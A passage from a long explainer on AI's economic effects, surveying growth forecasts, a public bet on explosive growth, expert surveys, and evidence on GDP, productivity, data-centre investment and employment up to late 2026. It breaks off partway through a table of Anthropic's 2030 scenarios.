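Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies more specifically to Jones and Tonetti, predicting that weak links will still limit growth after 2030 but that most will be things like energy rather than human labour. Better software is already making up for the limits of robot hands. Some jobs, such as caring for dementia patients, may resist automation, but they aren't needed to build more robots, mines and power stations. If so, that part of the economy could grow very fast even if care did not, and its output would count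 towards GDP. Someone would have to keep paying for the expansion, which brings back Moll and Imas's third assumption.

AI workers could shorten delays caused by a lack of skilled labour, such as those from a shortage of engineers or poor factory management. They could do much less about a law that voters want to keep, or about clinical trials, the weak link that Luis Garicano described to Mounk in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Garicano nevertheless expects AI to be as big as the Industrial Revolution. Moll and Imas reject comparing AI to a million extra workers, because human newcomers could do physical and personal work straight away and would also spend their wages.

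### The bet

In August 2026, Moll and four others agreed to a public bet on whether economic growth will become explosive. The terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as population for the bet, even if official statistics come to include AI systems.

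William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho. Imas is not a party to either bet, although his article with Moll says "We have put money on this". At odds of four to one, MacAskill comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and Moll if it is below. The odds don't show exactly what either believes, partly because money would be worth less to a winner in a country that had suddenly become much richer, so a believer in fast growth might reasonably ask for better odds. If MacAskill wins, the $40,000 will go to a charity he chooses that works on AI safety or similar risks.

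The bet tests a more extreme claim than the one Moll and Imas argue against. Moll would win even if US output per person grew by 14 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, about three times the baseline he and Imas suggest, and reached two and a half times its starting level.

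## What do economists, AI staff and forecasters predict?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), collects 14 forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. The predicted boost to yearly growth from AI ranges from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 30 points.

### The published range

Some of the forecasts come from institutions, such as the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Others come from academics, including Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, who made an estimate in 2023.

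| Forecast | Extra growth per year, in points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | Firms profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks AI could do |
| IMF (2025), for Europe | 0.2 | Almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's |
| OECD (2025), for the US and UK | 0.4–1.3 | Depends on how quickly firms adopt AI |
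| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68–1.3 | Higher inputs in Acemoglu's formula, or a repeat of the booms from electricity and computers |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | Firms have already adopted AI widely |
| BIS (2024) | 2.5 | Productivity grows 1.5 points faster, and investment rises too |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and speeds up innovation |
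| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 30 | Spending on AI computing rises about 50-fold |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, and the last two are total growth rates rather than additions to growth, though at 18 or 30 percent the difference hardly matters. Goldman Sachs's ten-year period begins only after widespread adoption, which in past technological booms followed the breakthrough by about 20 years.

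The low forecasts resemble one another partly because they share a method. The IMF economists assumed that AI could affect 19.9 percent of work, that firms would automate 23 percent of that, and that they would save 27 percent of the labour cost, which are nearly Acemoglu's numbers. Researchers writing for the European Central Bank also used his framework, and Penn Wharton took its 23 percent from the same study he used. The apparent consensus among the low forecasts therefore partly reflects one calculation repeated several times. The BIS also took its figure of 1.5 points of extra productivity growth from earlier work, including Goldman Sachs's.

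The forecast at the top of the table comes from Epoch AI's model, but Ege Erdil, its first author, said he did not personally predict 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years, because he expected it to take longer and because the model might be wrong. In the same model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, most of a year's US output. The model is more useful for showing what follows from its assumptions than for predicting when growth will reach that rate.

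Shenk put the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That figure matches the difference in total US output over ten years. Starting from $32 trillion in 2026, the economy would produce about $1,360 trillion in total by 2035 if it grew 30 percent a year, and about $350 trillion if it grew 2 percent.

An average forecast can also be far from the most likely outcome. In a 2026 paper, Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and an employee of the investment firm Point72, put expected long-run growth at about 7 percent a year, "but with substantial risk". For example, an 80 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 20 percent chance of 27 percent growth would average 7 percent, even though neither outcome is close to 7 percent.

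### Five groups answer the same questions

Published forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters choose their own questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same questions to 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, with prizes for the best explanations.

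Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, worked mainly with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded, paid for the study. Two of its 15 authors, Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, also work on models of explosive growth, so they had no obvious reason to want a result that favours modest growth.

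The respondents first judged how far AI would have advanced by the end of 2030, using three scenarios.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
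| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| **Economists' average probability** | **38.6%** | **47.4%** | **14.0%** |
| **Superforecasters** | **45.0%** | **42.4%** | **12.6%** |
| **General public** | **40.8%** | **41.0%** | **18.1%** |

Karger and colleagues group the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". These experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent chance, almost the same as the economists' 61 percent. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

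AI has advanced faster at software tasks than the scenarios suggest. In April 2026 Mythos Preview had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 17 hours, so AI may have met the slow scenario's software test more than four years early. Robots are further behind, and Shenk noted in May that they still struggled to fold laundry and wash dishes.

Each person then forecast GDP growth for the late 2020s and the late 2040s, both overall and under each of the three scenarios. The table gives each group's median forecast of average yearly growth, overall and in the rapid scenario. The last column shows the range that the typical respondent thought had an 80 percent chance of including actual growth.

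| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid | 80 percent range, 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The overall forecasts are close to the 2.4 percent annual growth that the US economy averaged from 2021 to 2025, but higher than most official and private forecasts of around 2 percent for the late 2020s. In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. US growth last averaged more than 3.5 percent over ten years from 1992 to 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists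 expected no more than that mostly because of the slow adoption and bottlenecks described in the previous section, along with an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars.

No group's middle forecast comes near 10 percent. The AI experts' middle forecast for the late 2040s is about 5.4 percent, the same as the middle of three growth scenarios that Anthropic published for 2030. The other two are 2.4 and 15.4 percent, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). But a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10 percent a year, the lower end of Amodei's range, in the late 2040s if progress was rapid, while three-quarters of the economists expected 4.5 percent or less.

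*AI's phony war?*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, concluded that the divide between technology leaders and economists mostly disappears when both have to make forecasts. The survey supports that conclusion only for the next few years and for rank-and-file experts. The people who make the boldest claims, such as Amodei and Musk, are not known to have taken part, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views.

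The middle forecasts also don't show that some people's low-end forecasts reflect fear of catastrophe rather than slow adoption. One economist entered −100 percent as the low-end forecast for 2050, meaning the end of the economy, because they saw at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Their high-end forecast was 20 percent growth. A superforecaster who also entered −100 percent saw a 40 percent chance that humanity would go extinct if someone developed AGI.

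### Jobs, wealth and policy in the survey

Economists expected a smaller share of Americans to be in the labor force if AI progressed faster. In January 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults had a job or were looking for one. Economists expected that share to fall to 58.3 percent by 2050 overall and to 55 percent in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the drop to 55 percent, some 10 million jobs, to AI. In the rapid scenario, economists also expected output per hour to grow by 4 percent a year, faster than GDP, which is consistent with a shrinking workforce. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023.

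The groups disagreed more about policy than about growth. Of six proposals, economists most often supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation, with up to $25,000 a year for courses. About 72 percent of economists and 79 percent of the public were in favour. Only 14 percent of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public, although economists thought it would bring more people into the workforce than any other proposal. A basic income of $1,000 a month was supported by 37 percent of economists and 48 percent of the public. Economists expected it to lower labour force participation by two percentage points and objected to the 15 percent sales tax that would fund it.

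None of the six policies changed the economists' median growth forecast by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Their preferences among the policies therefore depend mostly on cost and on what they think the government should do for people without work. Karger and colleagues asked about support for each policy in general, not under each scenario, so the answers don't show what economists would want if AI advanced rapidly.

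### How far to trust the survey

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 121, about 2.5 percent. Only two of the 69 economists were in the well-known group, which included Nobel laureates and leading government economists. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Giving more weight to the under-represented groups changed the results little, but weighting can correct only for differences the researchers measured. People willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may hold unusual views about it.

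The survey also showed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards 2 percent. Nearly half of the "AI experts" work in policy research, so the figures for that group don't show separately what people who build AI think.

Opinions about AI may have changed quickly even while the survey was open. In February 2026, another panel run by some of the same researchers answered a shorter version. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and its median AI expert gave 23 percent, compared with 15. Growth forecasts hardly differed. The panel's economists expected 3 percent growth in the late 2020s if progress was rapid, slightly less than the main sample. The two surveys had different respondents, so the higher probabilities may not mean that opinion had shifted. Both surveys ended before the mathematical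 proofs of autumn 2026, and the probabilities would probably be higher today.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from the published forecasts that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this on their survey data and found the opposite.

They fitted a probability curve to each respondent's low, middle and high forecasts and then combined the curves. The variance of the result, a standard measure of spread, has four parts. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, the shares are:

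| | One person's own uncertainty | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of AI, for a given level of progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| How far AI will progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from people being unsure, whatever they think about AI. The right-hand column measures disagreement, which is about 50 times as large for economic effects as for progress.

The survey's other numbers explain why. Economists expected growth of 3.3 percent in the rapid scenario and about 2.3 percent otherwise, a gap of one point. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than 6.7 percent, and another quarter gave it at least 20 percent. Moving from one of those probabilities to the other changes the overall forecast by very little:

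(0.20 − 0.067) × 1 point ≈ 0.13 points

By contrast, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a spread of 1.6 points.

The method can also produce a different answer. Karger and colleagues imagine one forecaster who sees a 40 percent chance of rapid progress and another who sees a 10 percent chance. Both expect growth of around 2 percent without rapid progress and 6 to 8 percent with it. The difference between scenarios then accounts for 89 percent of the variance.

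Even so, the calculation probably understates disagreement about AI itself. Each scenario combines software with robots, so two people who assume "rapid" progress may imagine different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little, because most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, expecting faster cognitive progress and slower robots. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress appear to disagree only about economics. Finally, the scenarios stop in 2030, and one economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 under all of them. In forecasts for the late 2040s, a disagreement about when AGI arrives can therefore look like a disagreement about its effects.

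Cunningham's explanation holds for the published forecasts at the two ends of the range. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI affects 5 percent of all tasks, and in Korinek and Suh's it does all of them. But people also disagree about the economics. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to Korinek and Suh's assumption. Yet the economists surveyed expect 3.5 percent growth in that scenario, while Korinek and Suh's model gives 18 percent. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes most of the disagreement to economists taking bottlenecks more seriously than AI optimists do. That fits the survey better than Cunningham's explanation does.

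### Two attempts to reach agreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament to see whether people could persuade one another about the risks of new technologies. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median superforecaster put the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100 at 5 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 25 percent.

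Participants explained their reasoning, read each other's arguments, and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand that group's best arguments. At the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' was still 25 percent, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

The participants had dozens of questions to answer, so perhaps they spent too little time on each. The institute therefore brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which they worked together to find out why they disagreed. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on it over two months and had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts still did not converge.

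The superforecasters' record gives their side only limited support. Most earned the title in a tournament on geopolitical events that scored them year by year, and nobody has a record of predicting the economy decades ahead. AI experts know the technology better, but they have no comparable record, and some of their careers depend on its success.

### Starting beliefs

Matt Clancy, who is still having the debate he had with Besiroglu in 2023, offered an explanation in Asterisk in August 2026. He thinks the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people are right not to change their minds much. Their opinions come mostly from their initial beliefs, which rest on a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

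Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows what he means. The odds of a claim being true change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose superforecasters and AI experts both hear an argument that is twice as likely to hold up if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. The superforecasters should move from 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) to about 10 percent, and the AI experts from 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3) to 40 percent, which would still leave them far apart. Raising the superforecasters to 25 percent would take evidence more than six times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. An economic model that can produce either ordinary or infinite growth is much weaker evidence than that.

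Clancy's explanation accounts for the lasting gap better than for how the gap changed. If both groups had judged the same arguments equally, their forecasts should have moved in the same direction. Instead, the AI experts kept their estimate while the superforecasters halved theirs, as if what they had heard was about twice as likely in a world without explosive growth as in one with it. So the two groups probably also interpreted the evidence differently, or treated the other side's failure to persuade them as evidence.

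Results could be stronger evidence than arguments if both sides state their predictions beforehand. Shenk suggests several tests. If Acemoglu is right that AI can do only tasks with a clear measure of success, copywriters' wages should fall while nurses and teachers keep their value. If Korinek is right that AI will gradually master harder work, wage gaps between occupations should shrink faster than retraining could explain. Adoption in hospitals and other regulated workplaces would show whether institutions hold AI back. More patents per research dollar, or more successful clinical trials, would be evidence that AI speeds up invention. In May 2026 Shenk thought the sceptics were ahead on these measures, but he noted that those who expect explosive growth had not predicted it for 2026.

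## What has AI done to the economy so far?

US growth in 2025 and 2026 has been fairly ordinary. GDP grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Milliyet's *ABD ekonomisi üçüncü çeyrekte yüzde 4,3 büyüdü* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, puts the next two quarters at 2.2 and 4.3 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1 percent in the third quarter itself. That was its best quarter since 2023, but the annual rate was less than half of the double-digit growth Musk predicted for the months from late December 2026.

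The summer figure may change again. BEA's first estimate was 3.4 percent, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes much of the upward revision to new data on software prices. When statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more software and therefore more output.

### Output per hour

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity at US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, as output rose by 3.7 percent and hours by 0.1 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter means little, because the annual rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent two quarters later, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Productivity rose by 2.1 percent over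 the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Since the end of 2019, US productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. AI probably explains little of the difference. The faster growth began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it is close to the average of 2.1 percent since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Business-sector productivity growth also slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025, although AI use rose. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, though they expect large and lasting effects later.

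If AI were already raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that can use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), also from the Federal Reserve, sorts industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have changed little over time. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), from the BEA, uses more detailed industry data. In its main model, AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

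### What building data centres adds to GDP

Spending on AI is much easier to find in the statistics than its results. Companies are putting about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, into US data centres and the equipment inside them, which is already more than the telecom boom of the late 1990s. The formula for GDP explains why this raises growth less than one might expect:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

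Suppose a company spends $100 million on a US data centre, including $75 million on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. Imports are subtracted because they are included in investment but were not produced in the United States, not because they make the country poorer. They count towards the GDP of the countries that made them, which is why the economist Paul Krugman thinks a fall in AI spending would mainly hurt Taiwan and South Korea, according to International Business Times UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*.

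The $25 million is real output, but it is not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. GDP includes a new data centre at its cost when the company builds it, whether or not customers ever use it. An electrician who wires a data centre produces about as much per hour as one who wires an office block. Productivity rises only later, if the finished data centre helps other people produce more in the same time.

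The Harvard economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's own model of the US economy, which has 284 equations. He compared the economy as it is with a simulated one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumed that 75 percent of it went on imports, including about 90 percent of the spending on computers but only 10 percent of the spending on construction. What remains is close to his result, that the boom has made GDP about 0.3 percent higher:

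1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%

The total rises to 0.6 percent after adding the effect of higher share prices, which make shareholders feel richer and spend more. In the model, the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has in fact fallen, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

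The estimate excludes any productivity gain from using AI. Furman believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also warns that his figures come from a single model. Trade data suggest that the import share could be higher than 75 percent, which would make the effect smaller.

Other estimates differ greatly because they count different things. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman that investment in computers and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure included imported equipment, and Furman cautioned at the time that growth would not have disappeared without the boom. Soto and colleagues subtract imports but include all software, much of which companies would have bought anyway. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their estimate for early 2026, and CBS News' *Data centers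 are unpopular* (2026) gives one from the consultancy Capital Economics.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Furman, first half of 2025 | All investment in computers and software, imported or not | 92 percent of growth |
| Soto and colleagues, first quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power facilities and computers, minus imports | 0.73 points of the quarter's annual growth rate |
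| Capital Economics, 2025 | Investment in AI | 0.3 points of the year's growth |
| Furman, mid-2024 to September 2026 | Data-centre spending above its earlier trend, minus imports | GDP 0.3 percent higher in total |

Imports of computers and parts lowered the second figure by 0.45 points. The figure in the last row is a total for more than two years, so it amounts to well under 0.2 points of growth a year.

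### How much firms use AI

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used AI tools by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In a regular Census Bureau survey, about 18 percent of firms said at the end of 2025 that they had used it in the previous two weeks, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the firms that use it employ more than 18 percent of workers. But in the survey, a company where one person asks a chatbot for help with a letter counts the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

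Surveys of how intensively AI is used find that most use is shallow. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives of typical US firms for the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The executives said AI had raised productivity, more through new products and higher demand than through lower costs, and expected larger gains in finance and skilled services. The gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived.

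AI companies' sales are harder to dismiss as evidence, because customers pay with their own money. Carollo and colleagues find that AI model developers have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Jared Bernstein, a former White House economist, puts the AI industry's revenue at just under $300 billion, compared with more than $1 trillion of capital spending since 2024.

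Revenue still does not measure what AI adds to the economy. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and its clients pay the same fees as before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises but the law firm's falls by as much. GDP grows only if the lawyers do more work or take on new clients. Some AI customers are start-ups spending investors' money, so their purchases partly reflect hopes of future profit.

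### Experiments with individual workers

Many controlled trials have found that AI helps people work faster or better, including the experiments with writers and customer-service agents that Acemoglu used for his forecast. In a trial at Procter & Gamble, individual employees with AI did as well at developing product ideas as teams without it, according to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026).

Some trials have found no gain, or a loss. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial was small and today's models are much better, so it is poor evidence about programming in late 2026. It is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time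 AI saves them, including those of the executives in the survey.

Results also depend on the task. In a 2023 trial, GPT-4 improved management consultants' speed and quality on work that suited it. On a problem the researchers chose because the model would handle it badly, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, said quality can also suffer when AI leads people to multitask or rely on it too much.

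As in Acemoglu's multiplication, even a solid gain on one task becomes small when spread over the whole economy. Suppose AI saves 30 percent of the time on a task that takes up a fifth of a job, and a quarter of all workers use it this way:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.015

The time people save with AI is 1.5 percent of working time. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and only if people used the time they saved to do more work. Soto and colleagues add that bottlenecks elsewhere in a firm can absorb the gain.

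### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has changed employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who studied records from a large US payroll company. They found that after generative AI became widespread, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent in relative terms. Tawil notes that a later version, from November 2025, puts the fall at 16 percent. Employment of older workers and of people in less exposed jobs did not fall.

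A "relative" fall in employment is a fall compared with other workers. If employment in exposed jobs stays at 100 while employment in comparable jobs grows from 100 to 115, the relative fall is 13 percent, even though nobody has lost a job. Soto and colleagues report from other research that firms have hired fewer young people rather than laying them off, which would fit this pattern. Layoffs across the economy were steady at about 1.6 million in September 2026.

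The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish data to test whether AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. If it did, their employment should have fallen most at firms that had adopted AI. According to a summary by Karger and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm used AI. Weaker demand or a change in how firms organise work could therefore be responsible in both countries. The test is not decisive, because employees can use chatbots whatever their employer decides, and a firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them later.

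Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. Davis (2026) found that employment in the most exposed US sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022. One would expect wages in those sectors to fall if firms needed fewer workers, but they had not. Average wages can mislead, though. If a firm has 80 senior staff on $100,000 and 20 juniors on $50,000 and stops replacing five juniors who leave, its average wage rises by about 2 percent without anyone getting a raise. Highfill and Samuels found that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the opposite of the Stanford result. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but that its effects on the overall labour market are small and mixed.

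Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have probably found a real change in who gets hired, but the Danish result makes it much less certain that AI caused most of the change.

### The productivity J-curve

New technologies have often taken years to raise measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. A shop that moved its paper stock records to a computer saved a clerk some time, but it gained much more once it linked those records to its suppliers and no longer needed a full warehouse.

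Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern as a J-curve in 2021. Measured productivity dips while a firm retrains staff and redesigns its work, because statisticians count the hours spent but not the improved organisation they produce. It rises steeply once the firm produces more with the same staff. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 products a day. If ten employees spend a year redesigning the work, output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10 percent. If the new organisation then lets all 100 employees make 120 products a day, productivity is 20 percent higher than at the start.

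The J-curve can explain why a modest productivity gain does not show up yet, but not why a large one doesn't. A constant amount of reorganising lowers the level of productivity once and then stops affecting its growth. To hide a gain of half a percentage point every year, firms would therefore have to divert another half percent of all working hours each year. After four years that would be 2 percent of hours, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week, which is believable. Hiding a gain of three points a year would take 12 percent of hours by then, or nearly five hours a week per worker.

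The J-curve argument can excuse a technology that never raises productivity, because the early years look the same whether or not gains follow. The argument is more persuasive for AI because many firms have barely begun to use it.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay, so it mostly misses the value of a free chatbot. If someone uses one instead of paying a translator $200 and saves the money, GDP falls although that person is no worse off. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the missing benefit by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The answers implied a benefit of about $97 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.3 percent of that year's GDP.

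People find such questions hard to answer. GDP has also missed benefits from free search engines and email for decades, so AI's unmeasured benefits would mean that living standards are improving faster than before only if those benefits are growing faster than the benefits of earlier free services did.

### Telling a slow start from a small effect

National productivity figures can reveal a large effect within a few years but might never confirm a small one. Suppose that productivity growth in a typical year strays one percentage point from its average for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over more years reduces this noise in proportion to the square root of their number. By the usual statistical standard, an increase has to be twice as large as the remaining noise, so the time needed to detect it is:

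years ≈ (2 ÷ extra growth in percentage points)²

If AI added 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, the increase would stand out after about two years. Cowen's half a point would take 16 years to stand out, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take more than 800. The ordinary growth figures since 2022 are good evidence that AI has not yet brought a large boost, but they are consistent with either no effect or Cowen's half a point.

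Comparisons between industries and firms could give an answer sooner, because ups and downs in the whole economy affect both sides of the comparison.

| Measurement | If gains are slow to arrive | If the effect is small | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity in exposed industries compared with others | The gap becomes wider than it was before 2022 | The gap stays about the same | Little change |
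| How intensively firms use AI | Use deepens for years after firms adopt it | Use levels off at occasional help | Adoption rising, use mostly shallow |
| Firms that use AI heavily compared with similar firms | Heavy users pull ahead after reorganising | No lasting difference | Measured gains smaller than executives report |

Researchers lack much of the data for the last two comparisons. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, says they still need accurate and detailed answers to basic questions, such as how many firms use AI and what for. Even with better data, it would be hard to isolate AI's effect, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early and might have grown faster anyway. A company could avoid this problem by giving AI to randomly chosen branches, as researchers do with individual workers, but the trial would have to last long enough for those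 branches to reorganise.

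## Who would receive the gains?

A bigger economy does not necessarily make everyone richer. Accelerationists such as Andreessen expect the gains to reach people mainly through lower prices. Critics object that people need an income to buy even cheap goods, and that if machines do the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines.

Who gains depends partly on what people buy. Suppose a household earns and spends $50,000 a year, half on things AI could make cheaper, such as manufactured goods and legal advice, and half on rent and care. If the first half becomes 90 percent cheaper, the same purchases would cost $27,500. The household's pay could fall by 30 percent, to $35,000, and it would still be better off. But land does not become more plentiful, and newly rich owners of machines may bid up its price. If rent and care also become 50 percent more expensive, the same purchases would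 cost $40,000, and the household earning $35,000 would be worse off.

Past growth reached most workers. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains that before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input and most people earned just enough to survive. Output in rich countries has since grown about 20-fold, and wages have risen with it because firms could build more machines while labor stayed scarce. Korinek expects AGI to end that scarcity, so he does not think past growth is a guide to what happens next.

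### Anthropic's three scenarios

In their Anthropic paper on the years to 2030, Korinek and colleagues divide US work into small tasks and sort workers into two groups. "Cognitive" workers, 62 percent of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. In the model, AI does not affect the work of everyone else, from builders to cooks. Each scenario is based on six assumptions about 2030.

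| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of that use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
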